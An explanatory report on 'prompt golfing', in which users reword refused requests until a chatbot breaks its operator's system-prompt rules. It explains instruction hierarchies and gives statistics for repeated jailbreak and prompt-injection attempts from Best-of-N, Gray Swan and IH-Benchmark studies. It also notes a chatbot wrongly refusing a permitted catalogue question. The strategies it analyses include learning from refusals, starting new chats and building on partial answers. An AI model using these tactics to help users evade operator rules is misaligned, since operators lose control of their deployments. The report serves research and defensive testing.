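# Prompt golfing: rewording requests to get past a chatbot's system prompt

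## What prompt golfing is and what it acts on

Prompt golfing means repeatedly rewording a refused request until a chatbot does what its system prompt forbids. A system prompt is text that the company deploying a language model places before the conversation to set the model's task and rules. Users normally do not see it. Companies use system prompts to turn a general model into a narrow product, such as a homework tutor or a help desk. The model still has nearly all of its other abilities, and prompt golfers try to use them.

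For example, an electronics shop's system prompt might limit its website chatbot to the shop's own products. A customer asks the chatbot for a short program to sort a list of names, and it declines and offers to talk about laptops instead. The customer asks more politely, then gives a reason for needing the program, then ties the request to a laptop in the catalog, then asks for the same thing in another format. Eventually the chatbot writes the program. Nobody is hurt, and any general chatbot would have written it at the first request, but the shop pays for the computing and its chatbot has broken its instructions.

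"Prompt golfing" is an informal term with no standard definition. "Prompt golf" is also a game in which players try to get a given output from a model with the shortest possible prompt. It is modeled on code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest program. In this report, prompt golfing means rewording refused requests, regardless of their length.

The operator is the company that deploys the model and writes the system prompt. It is often a customer of the company that trained the model, as the shop would be, but sometimes it is the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. A prompt-level guardrail is a restriction that exists only as an instruction in the system prompt, like the shop's.

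### From messages to a reply

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also defines the parts of a conversation. The model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. Messages from OpenAI have the role "system", those from the company that built the application have the role "developer", and those from the person typing have the role "user". The model's own replies are "assistant" messages, and output from programs it calls, such as a web search, arrives in "tool" messages. The shop's instructions are therefore a developer message, although most people would still call them the system prompt.

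OpenAI does use a separate layer, and operators may not know what it contains. In August 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who collects system prompts on his blog, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface. The model answered correctly, which it could only have done using hidden text. He then added his own instruction to speak French, and the model gave the date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the hidden text.

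Software joins these messages into a single sequence, marks where each role begins and ends, and splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application sets the roles, so the shop's customer cannot relabel a question as an instruction from the shop. But the customer controls every word in the user's part, and the model processes those words together with the shop's rule. The role markers are also input to the model. Training determines how much they affect the output, and models sometimes treat text from one role as if it came from another.

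With each new turn the software submits the conversation again, earlier refusals included, unless the user opens a new chat. The reply then comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them on the highest-scoring token when it is low. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it.

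Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the shop's rule and the customer's question, the tokens that open a refusal have a combined probability of 97% and those that open a helpful answer have 3%. Then about three in a hundred identical requests get a reply that starts by helping, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, such a reply tends to keep helping. As *T* approaches zero, this variation largely disappears, but users of commercial chatbots rarely get to choose *T*. A resend is a refused request submitted again in the same or nearly the same words. In a new chat, a resend draws again from much the same probabilities, while rewording changes the scores that determine them.

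### Why the rule is not a lock

Unlike its chatbot, the shop's order database has an access control. A customer who wants to see somebody else's order needs an account with the right permission, and a program checks the account against a list before releasing anything. The wording of the request doesn't affect the check.

The rule about discussing only products depends on the model's training, with no such program to enforce it. Developers train the model on many conversations in which replies that obey the operator's text score higher, and this makes a refusal more probable after a rule like the shop's and a question like the customer's. This learned preference may be very strong, but its strength depends on the wording of the rule and the request, and on the rest of the conversation.

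Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a measurement that illustrates this, though for a suggestion rather than a ban. According to documentation that Willison quoted in November 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 small coding tasks with and without a sentence telling the model that it owned the code base. The model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and about 75% with it. Even with the sentence, then, the model did not merge the code in about a quarter of runs. A plain prohibition may well work much more reliably, though experiments would have to show how much more, but it also works by shifting the odds.

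An operator can put real access controls around a model. If the shop's chatbot has no connection to the payment system, no wording will make it issue a refund. Programming help can't be blocked in the same way, because the chatbot must be able to write text.

### What operators write, and why

System-prompt rules are often very specific. The base instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, forbid any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless the user's query clearly calls for it, presumably because the model kept mentioning them. Willison recorded these instructions in April 2026, for the model GPT-5.5. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, including old versions back to July 2024, and in 2026 Willison noted that a new one strongly discouraged reproducing song lyrics. Some rules do more than restrict the user's topics.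 For example, a line Anthropic added in November 2025 lets Claude insist on respectful treatment when a person insults it.

Sometimes the rules in a system prompt make up a whole product. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, and said that it ran on system instructions written with teachers and education researchers. The text that Willison recovered has the model guide students with questions and hints, and prohibits doing their homework for them. A student who has ten minutes left and only needs the answer has a reason to reword the request, since the underlying model can solve the exercise and does so in ordinary ChatGPT.

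Other rules are quick fixes. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out on 9 July 2025 with two faults. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", from a viral meme about an earlier Grok. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. By 15 July xAI had edited the system prompt to require independent analysis and to tell the model to avoid searching when a question concerned its own identity or preferences. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, to cover users who requested the search outright. An operator who patches rules this way is rewording its system prompt in response to how users word their requests.

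The six-day turnaround is the main reason companies work like this. Retraining a model takes longer, costs far more, and can unintentionally change other behavior. Most operators cannot do it anyway, because they rent the model from somebody else. A line added to the system prompt takes effect at once and is just as easy to remove. Willison, writing about study mode, was struck by how much AI companies can achieve with careful system prompts alone.

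Just before Grok 4 launched, the previous version produced antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found it credulous to blame a prompt edit, since the same edit would not push other models nearly so far. His point seems right, and it applies to restrictions too. The effect of a line of prompt text depends on the model's training, so a rule that held on an older model may not hold on a newer one. Similarly, Willison reports that OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 recommends that companies start afresh with the smallest prompt that does the job and test from there, rather than carry over every instruction they wrote for an older model.

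### Who is supposed to win a conflict

The instruction hierarchy is the order of priority that a model should give to instructions from its developer, the operator, the user and tools. It determines whom the model should follow when, for example, a shop and its customer want different things. OpenAI revised its version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the new text with the old and judged this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The finer levels of the 2025 edition are therefore still a good guide.

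| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec | Nobody in a conversation | No full text of a protected book, even from an operator's "library assistant" |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The operator, over OpenAI's defaults | OpenAI | The shop's limit to its own products |
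| User | The user, over OpenAI's defaults | The operator, or the user in a later message | Care over side effects, a root rule until October 2026 |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Operator or user, even by implication | No swearing, until a user asks for a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attached files | Any instruction with authority | A command inside a web page |

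An operator can therefore narrow the subject, fix the tone, give the model a persona and switch off defaults that a user might have liked. OpenAI says it generally gives operators broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. But an operator cannot lift a root rule or a system rule. The library assistant in the table comes from an example in the Spec. In that example, the operator's text authorizes the model to print any book in full, but when a user asks for one, the correct reply is still to refuse and offer a summary.

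The Spec also sets out how the model should settle a conflict between instructions. The model gathers every instruction that might apply and gives each the level of the message it came in. It drops any instruction that goes against the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level replaces, and follows the rest. In the shop's case, the limit to products has developer level and the request for a program has user level, so the model should drop the request. A reworded request replaces the customer's earlier one but still has only user level, so if the substance stays the same, the answer should too. The Spec names the kinds of pressure that should make no difference: commands to disregard earlier instructions, moral appeals, clever arguments about how to read the rules, and attempts to draw the model into another persona.

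An operator doesn't have to ban a request explicitly for the model to turn it down. In another of the Spec's examples, the operator's text only describes an agent for a recipe app, and the user asks for the latest sports news. The correct reply steers back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the operator's instructions. This emphasis on purpose has grown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive and use judgment where the instructions run out, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that being faithful to instructions in this sense does not mean obeying them to the letter. This should help a model handle off-topic requests that no operator thought to list. Arguably it also gives a persistent user more to work with, since it is easier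 to reword a request to fit a purpose than to fit a list.

Users can cancel rules they set for themselves, but the shop's customer can't cancel the shop's rule, however explicit their wording. Mowshowitz discusses a user who asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. Under the revised Spec, if the user later orders a cake, the model should check with them first. If the order expressly cancels the earlier request, the model should let it through, because both messages have the same rank. Mowshowitz would like people to be able to bind themselves more tightly than that.

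Anthropic also uses the word "operator" and sets a similar order. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. It compares the operator to a manager whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without demanding a reason. The order is not strict, because users keep some protections that no operator may remove. Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between the two companies, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Both companies agree that an operator such as the shop may limit the model to its products, and that the customer should get a courteous refusal.

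Both companies train their models to follow these documents, but the documents describe intended behavior, which may not match what the models do. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and the 2025 edition carried the same warning. Prompt golfing exploits the differences between intended and actual behavior.

### What prompt golfing is not

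Prompt golfing means getting a model to break a rule in the operator's system prompt, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to write a sorting program. People call this a jailbreak, but they also use that word for getting a model to do what its training forbids, such as giving weapons advice. You can tell the two apart by removing the system prompt and asking again. The model will write the sorting program immediately, because only the operator's rule prevented it. It will still refuse to give weapons advice, because its developer trained it to refuse, and developers usually put much more effort into such limits than operators put into their rules. You therefore can't infer much about the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from the success rate of the other.

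Extracting the system prompt differs from prompt golfing because the user wants to read the operator's text, not get around it. Willison extracted study mode's prompt by asking for the instructions in several ways. He got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably genuine, since a model making up a prompt would be likely to vary it. Extraction can help with prompt golfing, because a user who knows a rule's exact wording can look for requests it doesn't clearly cover. But a user can also extract a prompt and still follow it, or break a rule without having seen it. When a company publishes its prompt, as Anthropic does for its apps, users can still try to get around the rules without needing to extract them.

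In prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party and reach the model through a document, a web page or a tool. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. At the end of the article, somebody has planted a request to search the user's mail for a Social Security number and forward it. The right response is to draft the summary, point out the odd request and not act on it unless the user confirms. Quoted text has no authority under the Spec, but this user pasted the article without quotation marks, so the planted request looks like the user's own. Prompt golfing differs from injection because the user applies the pressure, and the operator rather than the user bears the consequences.

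Many people who reword a refused request aren't applying pressure. Their request was legitimate, and the model turned it down by mistake. Suppose the shop's customer asks which laptop in the catalog can run a certain programming tool. The question is about the shop's products, but the chatbot refuses because it contains the word "programming". If the customer explains and the chatbot then answers, no rule has been broken. The initial refusal went against the Spec, which says the model should never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. Such cases are common when rules have exceptions. For example, a Codex user who is building a fantasy game can legitimately ask for goblins, but may need a second message to make that clear.

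The two customers look much alike in a chat log, because each is refused, rewords the request and gets an answer. Telling them apart requires reading the operator's rule and deciding whether it covered the request. Without that check, a count of reworded requests that succeeded will overstate the rule-breaking.

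## Why repeated attempts raise the odds

Suppose that each time the shop's customer asks for the sorting program, the chatbot writes it with probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is the product of n such factors, (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

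At p = 3%, the figure in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. At p = 15%, it is about 80%. The customer needs 23 attempts to reach even odds at 3% and five at 15%. An operator who tests each request once learns p, which may look reassuringly small, but a customer who tries n times has a P(n) chance of succeeding at least once.

### Easy requests and hard ones

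The formula applies to one request at a time, and p differs between requests. The shop's chatbot might readily write a spreadsheet formula for comparing laptop prices but almost never write a history essay. One way to model this variation is with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is far below 1, most requests have a p close to zero and a few have a large p.

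The density of this distribution is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). To find the share of requests that the chatbot still refuses after n attempts, we multiply the density by (1 − p)^n and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes b to b + n, so the answer has a closed form:

R(n) = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+n) / [Γ(b) Γ(a+b+n)] ≈ [Γ(a+b) / Γ(b)] · n^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation on the right is good once n is fairly large. It is a power law, so it falls much more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^n.

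The table compares two imaginary chatbots. For both, 2% of first attempts get past the system prompt. The table shows the share of requests on which a user has succeeded at least once.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 2% | p follows Beta(0.1, 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 38% |

In the right-hand column, about 6% of requests have a p above 10%, and the chatbot soon complies with these. Half the requests have a p below about one in 7,500, and it hardly ever complies with those. With a = 0.1, halving the share still refused takes about a thousand times as many attempts. Testing each request once can't distinguish the two chatbots, although one withstands repeated attempts far better.

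A run of refusals is also evidence that the user's request is a hard one. Under the Beta model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is a/(a + b + n). In this example it starts at 2% and is under 0.2% after 50 refusals. It falls because users with easy requests succeed and stop, not because any request becomes harder. So if later attempts in a chat log succeed less often, that is weak evidence that the model has become stricter with persistent users.

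### Tests with up to 10,000 attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made repeated sampling a standard attack. A program resubmits a harmful request with random alterations until the model answers. On most of the models tested, success rose with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why this was a power law when the formula for repeated attempts at a single request predicts an exponential.

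They re-examined data on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, sent to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. The failure rate for each request did fall exponentially with repeated attempts, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The power law therefore requires enough nearly impossible requests, in the right proportions. The theory also explains the one exception, Llama 3 8B. Every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no cluster of nearly impossible requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

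A developer can forecast the effect of many attempts from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a Beta distribution to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000. Across three attack methods, two models and two automated judges of success, their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^n, was off by 12.04 points. It tends to underestimate the success rate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

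The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but it seems to fail at large n. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests and gave them to two small Qwen models. Under a true power law the exponent would stay constant, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, fitted better. It has fewer requests with a p extremely close to zero than the Beta distribution does. When fitted to 100 attempts, it predicted the share of requests still refused after more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

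Biroli also disputes the finding in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) that growth in success can switch from polynomial to exponential. He argues that in a finite test set, eventually only the hardest request has yet to succeed, and a single request always follows the exponential formula. His data support this, since the switch came later when he used more requests. His absolute success rates are less reliable than the shape of his curves. When people checked a sample of replies from one model, they agreed with only 14% of the harmful flags from his main automated judge and 79% of those from a stricter judge. The log-normal forecasts held up under both judges.

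For someone rewording requests by hand, the disagreement about 10,000 attempts matters little. The simple formula is often a fair guide over the first ten or so attempts, but it can be badly wrong over a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong prompt injection attacks got through to Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attack had faced the same p of 4.7%, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

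Newer models have much lower rates. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

At rates this low, (1 − p)^n is close to 1 − np, so ten attempts are nearly ten times as likely to succeed as one. Among other companies' models, the strongest had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. All these figures depend on the choice of attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) uses an earlier version of the benchmark and reports rates for Opus 5 of only 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

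The same Anthropic document shows how unevenly failures can be distributed across scenarios. Gray Swan trained an attacking program, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. If p were uniform, Shade would have succeeded at least once in nearly all 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 27. Safety filters had redirected more than half of those requests to an older model, which may explain part of the unevenness. However, Claude Sonnet 5 answered all its requests itself and showed the same pattern. Shade succeeded on 0.3% of its attempts, with successes in 7 scenarios, while a uniform p would predict successes in about 18.

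These tests use harmful requests or instructions planted by third parties, and none involves a customer trying to get around a shop's rule. We can therefore infer little from their values of p about an operator's ban on off-topic questions. I expect the general shape to carry over, because it requires only that requests differ in difficulty.

### What rewording adds to resending

Rewording works better than resending even if the user picks new wordings at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all possible wordings of the sorting request never work and the other half work 6% of the time. A random wording then has a 3% chance of working on a single try. A customer who makes 50 attempts in new chats, with a new random wording each time, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending one random wording all 50 times lowers that chance to 48%, because half the time the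 wording is one that never works.

In Biroli's model, part of the barrier to a harmful reply comes from the request itself, and part comes from the particular altered version of it. For the first few replies, resending one version is about as productive as making another, but after that the returns from resending diminish. He estimates that this change comes after roughly 2 to 15 replies for the four chat models he tested. He mostly altered requests by adding numerical noise inside the chat models, which ordinary users can't do, but a smaller test that changed individual characters showed the same pattern.

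People usually use the chatbot's replies to decide how to reword a request. When the shop's chatbot replies that it can only discuss products in the catalog, the customer learns what the rule is for and can tie the next request to a product. If the chatbot offers an outline but no code, the customer learns roughly where the line is. Every refusal also rules out one approach, so the chance of success, p, tends to rise from one attempt to the next. Random alterations offer much less to learn from. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the requests.

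Feng and colleagues' results suggest that well-chosen rewordings need far fewer attempts than random ones. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded on about 83% of harmful requests after 200 attempts, while a model trained to rewrite requests using known strategies reached about 84% after 20. A method that does worse on the first attempt can also do better after several. The random changes started with a lower success rate than appending machine-generated text to the request, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

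In a more extreme case, a new version of Gray Swan's Shade, trained longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5, up from 2.68%, and on 19.47% against Sonnet 5, up from 0.3%. Both versions faced the same models and 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had trained on the scenarios it then faced, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. A customer rewording a refused request has no comparable training. Still, the comparison suggests the quality of attempts can matter far more than their number.

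### When attempts are not independent

The formula needs only a small change to cover attempts that affect one another. Let p_i be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Then

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Suppose a customer has a 3% chance of success on the first attempt and learns enough from each refusal to add two percentage points to the next. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 73%, compared with 26% if every attempt has a 3% chance. If each refusal instead halves the next attempt's chance, the overall chance of success is at most about 6%, however many attempts the customer makes.

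Staying in the same chat can raise or lower p_i. Earlier refusals generally make another refusal more likely, and a series of similar requests can make the user's aim obvious, but the user can also build on a partial answer. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, generally kept refusing when a user repeatedly reframed a harmful request. But in one conversation about a list of invented political supporters, the model declined each time while describing in prose how someone could put such a list together. Counting that conversation as ten refusals or as one partial success would give very different values of P(n).

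A new chat clears the history, but it doesn't clear the account. If the operator limits users to five attempts, a p of 3% gives them 14% at most. Detection has a similar effect. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the operator blocks the account. The user's eventual chance of success is then

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.1)]

which is about 24% at p = 3%, even for someone who would never give up. Anthropic makes the same point about real attackers, whose repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. A shop is unlikely to block customers for asking about sorting programs, so this protection is probably weakest for the harmless off-topic requests that prompt golfing often involves.

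### A theorem about what some prompt can do

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training can't make a model safe against every prompt.

They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and treat the trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

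P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that α is above zero, however small. The second is that the bad component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. The third concerns text that the bad component produces: on average, each new sentence must be more probable under that component than under the good one, by more than β in the natural logarithm of the ratio. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

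(1/β) [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayesian updating. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds of that component by about e^β, so its weight grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a tiny starting weight α adds only a few sentences to the prompt needed. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for the Llama models they studied. With log(1/α) = 30, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3.4, so four sentences are enough to bring out a component with a starting weight of one in ten trillion.

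Two further theorems, with stronger assumptions, apply more directly to prompt golfing. One covers a fixed prompt of well-behaved text placed where a system prompt would be. With high probability, a prompt that overcomes this text still exists, but the length it needs grows in proportion to the length of the fixed text. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, such text delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence. The other theorem covers conversations, where the model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect as the fixed prompt, so the user needs more text in total than in a single message. This is a formal version of the point about earlier refusals, and a reason to start a new chat.

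How well this result applies to actual chatbots depends mainly on the mixture assumption. Nobody can separate a real model into the two components, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the model to misbehave and used it as a substitute for the bad one. The fixed prompt in their theorem is also just text typical of good behavior, whereas developers now train models to give the operator's messages priority over the user's. That training could make α smaller or change β, but unless it removes the unwanted behavior entirely, some prompt can still produce that behavior in a model that meets the other assumptions.

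Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only whether a prompt exists and how long it is. It doesn't give the probability that a person will think of that prompt, or how many attempts that would take. Wolf and colleagues wrote their prompts by sampling sentences from a copy of the model they had trained to misbehave, which a shop's customer doesn't have. A customer who starts a new chat each time, learns nothing from the refusals and gives up after four attempts at p = 3% has only about an 11% chance of getting the program.

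## Experiments that set user requests against system rules

An operator can test how well its rules hold by putting a rule in the system prompt, sending a user message that conflicts with it, and checking which of the two the reply follows. In the shop example, the rule limits the chatbot to the shop's own products, the user asks for the sorting program, and the tester checks whether the reply contains a program. Researchers repeat this over many rules and requests and report a compliance rate, the share of conflict tests in which the model follows the higher-priority rule. The remaining share is the violation rate. If each request is tried once, this rate estimates the average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

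Most of these experiments use rules that are harmless to break, such as a ban on a particular word or a requirement to answer in English. If a rule banned weapons advice, a model's refusal could come from its safety training rather than the system prompt. Developers don't train models to avoid ordinary words, so a model that avoids one despite a user's request is presumably following the system prompt. Harmless rules are also easy to check, because a few lines of code can search a reply for a word or count its sentences.

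Violations can be ambiguous too. A model that writes twelve sentences when the system prompt allows ten may have followed the user's request instead of the rule, or it may have miscounted. Researchers therefore run controls that pair the same kind of rule with a request that doesn't conflict with it. If the model follows the rule in the controls but breaks it in the conflict tests, the conflict is the likely cause.

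### Early tests with conflicting style rules

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) added pairs of conflicting style rules to 100 writing tasks, with one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message. The six pairs included English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The researchers also swapped the rules in every pair, so that a model's preference for one style would not be mistaken for obedience. When given only one rule, the six models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies. When the rules conflicted, the share of replies that followed only the system rule averaged between 9.6% and 45.8%, depending on the model.

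In many of these conflicts, the models followed the rule that matched their default tendencies. When both rules were in the user's message with no stated priority, all six models leaned towards lowercase text and towards replies of more than ten sentences. These leanings often persisted when the system message required the opposite. Explaining which rule had priority helped more than putting that rule in the system message. When Geng and colleagues labeled the two rules and stated which should take priority, GPT-4o chose correctly in 71.4% of replies, up from 47.0%. This rose to 75.1% when the statement was in the user's message, where it should have carried less authority.

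Perhaps the models treated the style rule as a default that users may change, since a shop, for example, might not mind a customer asking its chatbot for a shorter answer. Geng and colleagues also tested a version that told the model it must always follow the system rule, which leaves less room for that reading. GPT-4o's compliance rose from 47.0% to 63.8% with short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer, more detailed ones, so the ambiguity can explain only some of the failures.

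*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine kinds of task, each in three versions. The first put all the instructions in a single user message, the second spread compatible instructions over several roles, and the third made the instructions conflict. GPT-4o scored 91.9%, 91.0% and 70.0%, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B matched it on the single message, with 92.3%, but fell to 78.8% when compatible instructions came in several roles and to 14.0% under conflict. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8% under conflict. Some of the nine tasks involve instructions planted in tool output, but on single-turn formatting rules, only the system message and the user disagree. On those rules, GPT-4o fell from 89.0% to 49.5%.

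Firm wording also affected which instruction the models followed. On text-generation tasks, they averaged 28.3% when both instructions were mild, 50.6% when only the higher-priority one was strict, and 10.4% when only the conflicting one was strict. If the instruction hierarchy worked, firmer wording alone would not help a user. The models averaged 59.5% when the conflict lay in an earlier turn of the conversation, but 17.7% when the conflicting instruction was in the latest message. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a general statement of the hierarchy to the system message made no noticeable difference.

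### IH-Benchmark

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of rules in *IH-BENCHMARK*. The benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict and 365 are controls. In 499 of the conflicts, a user's request goes against the system prompt. The other 1,824 place the conflicting instruction in a tool's output, so they test prompt injection. The researchers ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations, counting a model separately at each reasoning setting.

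The 499 user conflicts cover 20 kinds of rule, including several that a shop might write, such as staying on one topic, not recommending competitors and not revealing customer data. Code checks most replies, and a judge model helps grade the 1,103 scenarios where the reply's meaning matters. The judge model's pass or fail decisions matched those of human labelers on all 300 replies in a sample. The averages weight each category of rule equally, regardless of how many scenarios it contains.

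When users' requests conflicted with the system prompt, models complied with the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. On the controls, where the requests were compatible with it, they succeeded 96.6% of the time. Most of the violations therefore seem to come from the conflict, not from a general inability to follow the rules. Individual models ranged from 56.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 98.5% for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting. Models that reason before answering tended to do better. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% with reasoning and 71.7% without it, and GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% with reasoning switched off.

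Much of the difference between these figures and those from the earlier studies comes from the tests rather than from progress in the models. GPT-4o, which was tested in all three studies but not always in the same version, averaged 40.8% in *Control Illusion* and 49.5% on IHEval's single-turn formatting rules, but 85.7% on IH-Benchmark's user conflicts. Even on IH-Benchmark's rules about wording and format, it reached 79.9%. A likely reason is that the earlier tests made the model choose between two conflicting style instructions, while many of IH-Benchmark's rules are clear prohibitions. Compliance rates are therefore best compared within one benchmark.

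Within IH-Benchmark, the kind of rule made a large difference:

| What the rule governs | Average compliance | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | 72.6% to 100% |
| How the model may use a tool | 91.5% | 65.7% to 100% |
| Wording, language and format | 84.5% | 39.2% to 98.9% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 55.5% to 98.8% |
| Keeping information private | 82.0% | 47.8% to 99.5% |
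| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 35.8% to 100% |

The shop's rule belongs in the top row. Rules that keep the model to one permitted topic did even better than the row's average, at 97.1%. When models broke a ban on a topic, the judge found more partial answers (5.4% of these conflict tests) than full ones (3.7%). A partial answer still counts as a violation, and a persistent user can build on it.

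Compliance was lowest, at 53.2%, for a ban on all tool calls. It was 70.4% when the ban exempted one named tool, and 89.5% when it covered only one tool. The blanket ban may be harder to follow because the prompt lists available tools alongside an instruction not to use any of them. An operator can usually avoid the problem by not connecting the tools, which blocks access instead of relying on the model to comply.

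*OffTopicEval* (2025) found less encouraging results for topic limits. This benchmark covers several languages and subject areas, and tests whether an assistant built for one purpose answers the questions it should and refuses the rest. Every model tested was highly unreliable, including the strongest. Short prompt additions that direct the model back to the question or to the system prompt improved refusals substantially. The two results may be compatible, because the system prompt in IH-Benchmark states a limit and half of the request types challenge it openly, whereas an assistant told only its general purpose has to work out which questions fall outside it. *OffTopicEval* also tested earlier models. An operator who only describes the chatbot's job, without stating what is off limits, should probably not count on 97%.

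#### Do the same requests keep failing?

If every request had the average 6.2% chance of breaking a rule on topics and opinions, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 47% of the time. Resending a request helps much less if a few requests account for most of the violations.

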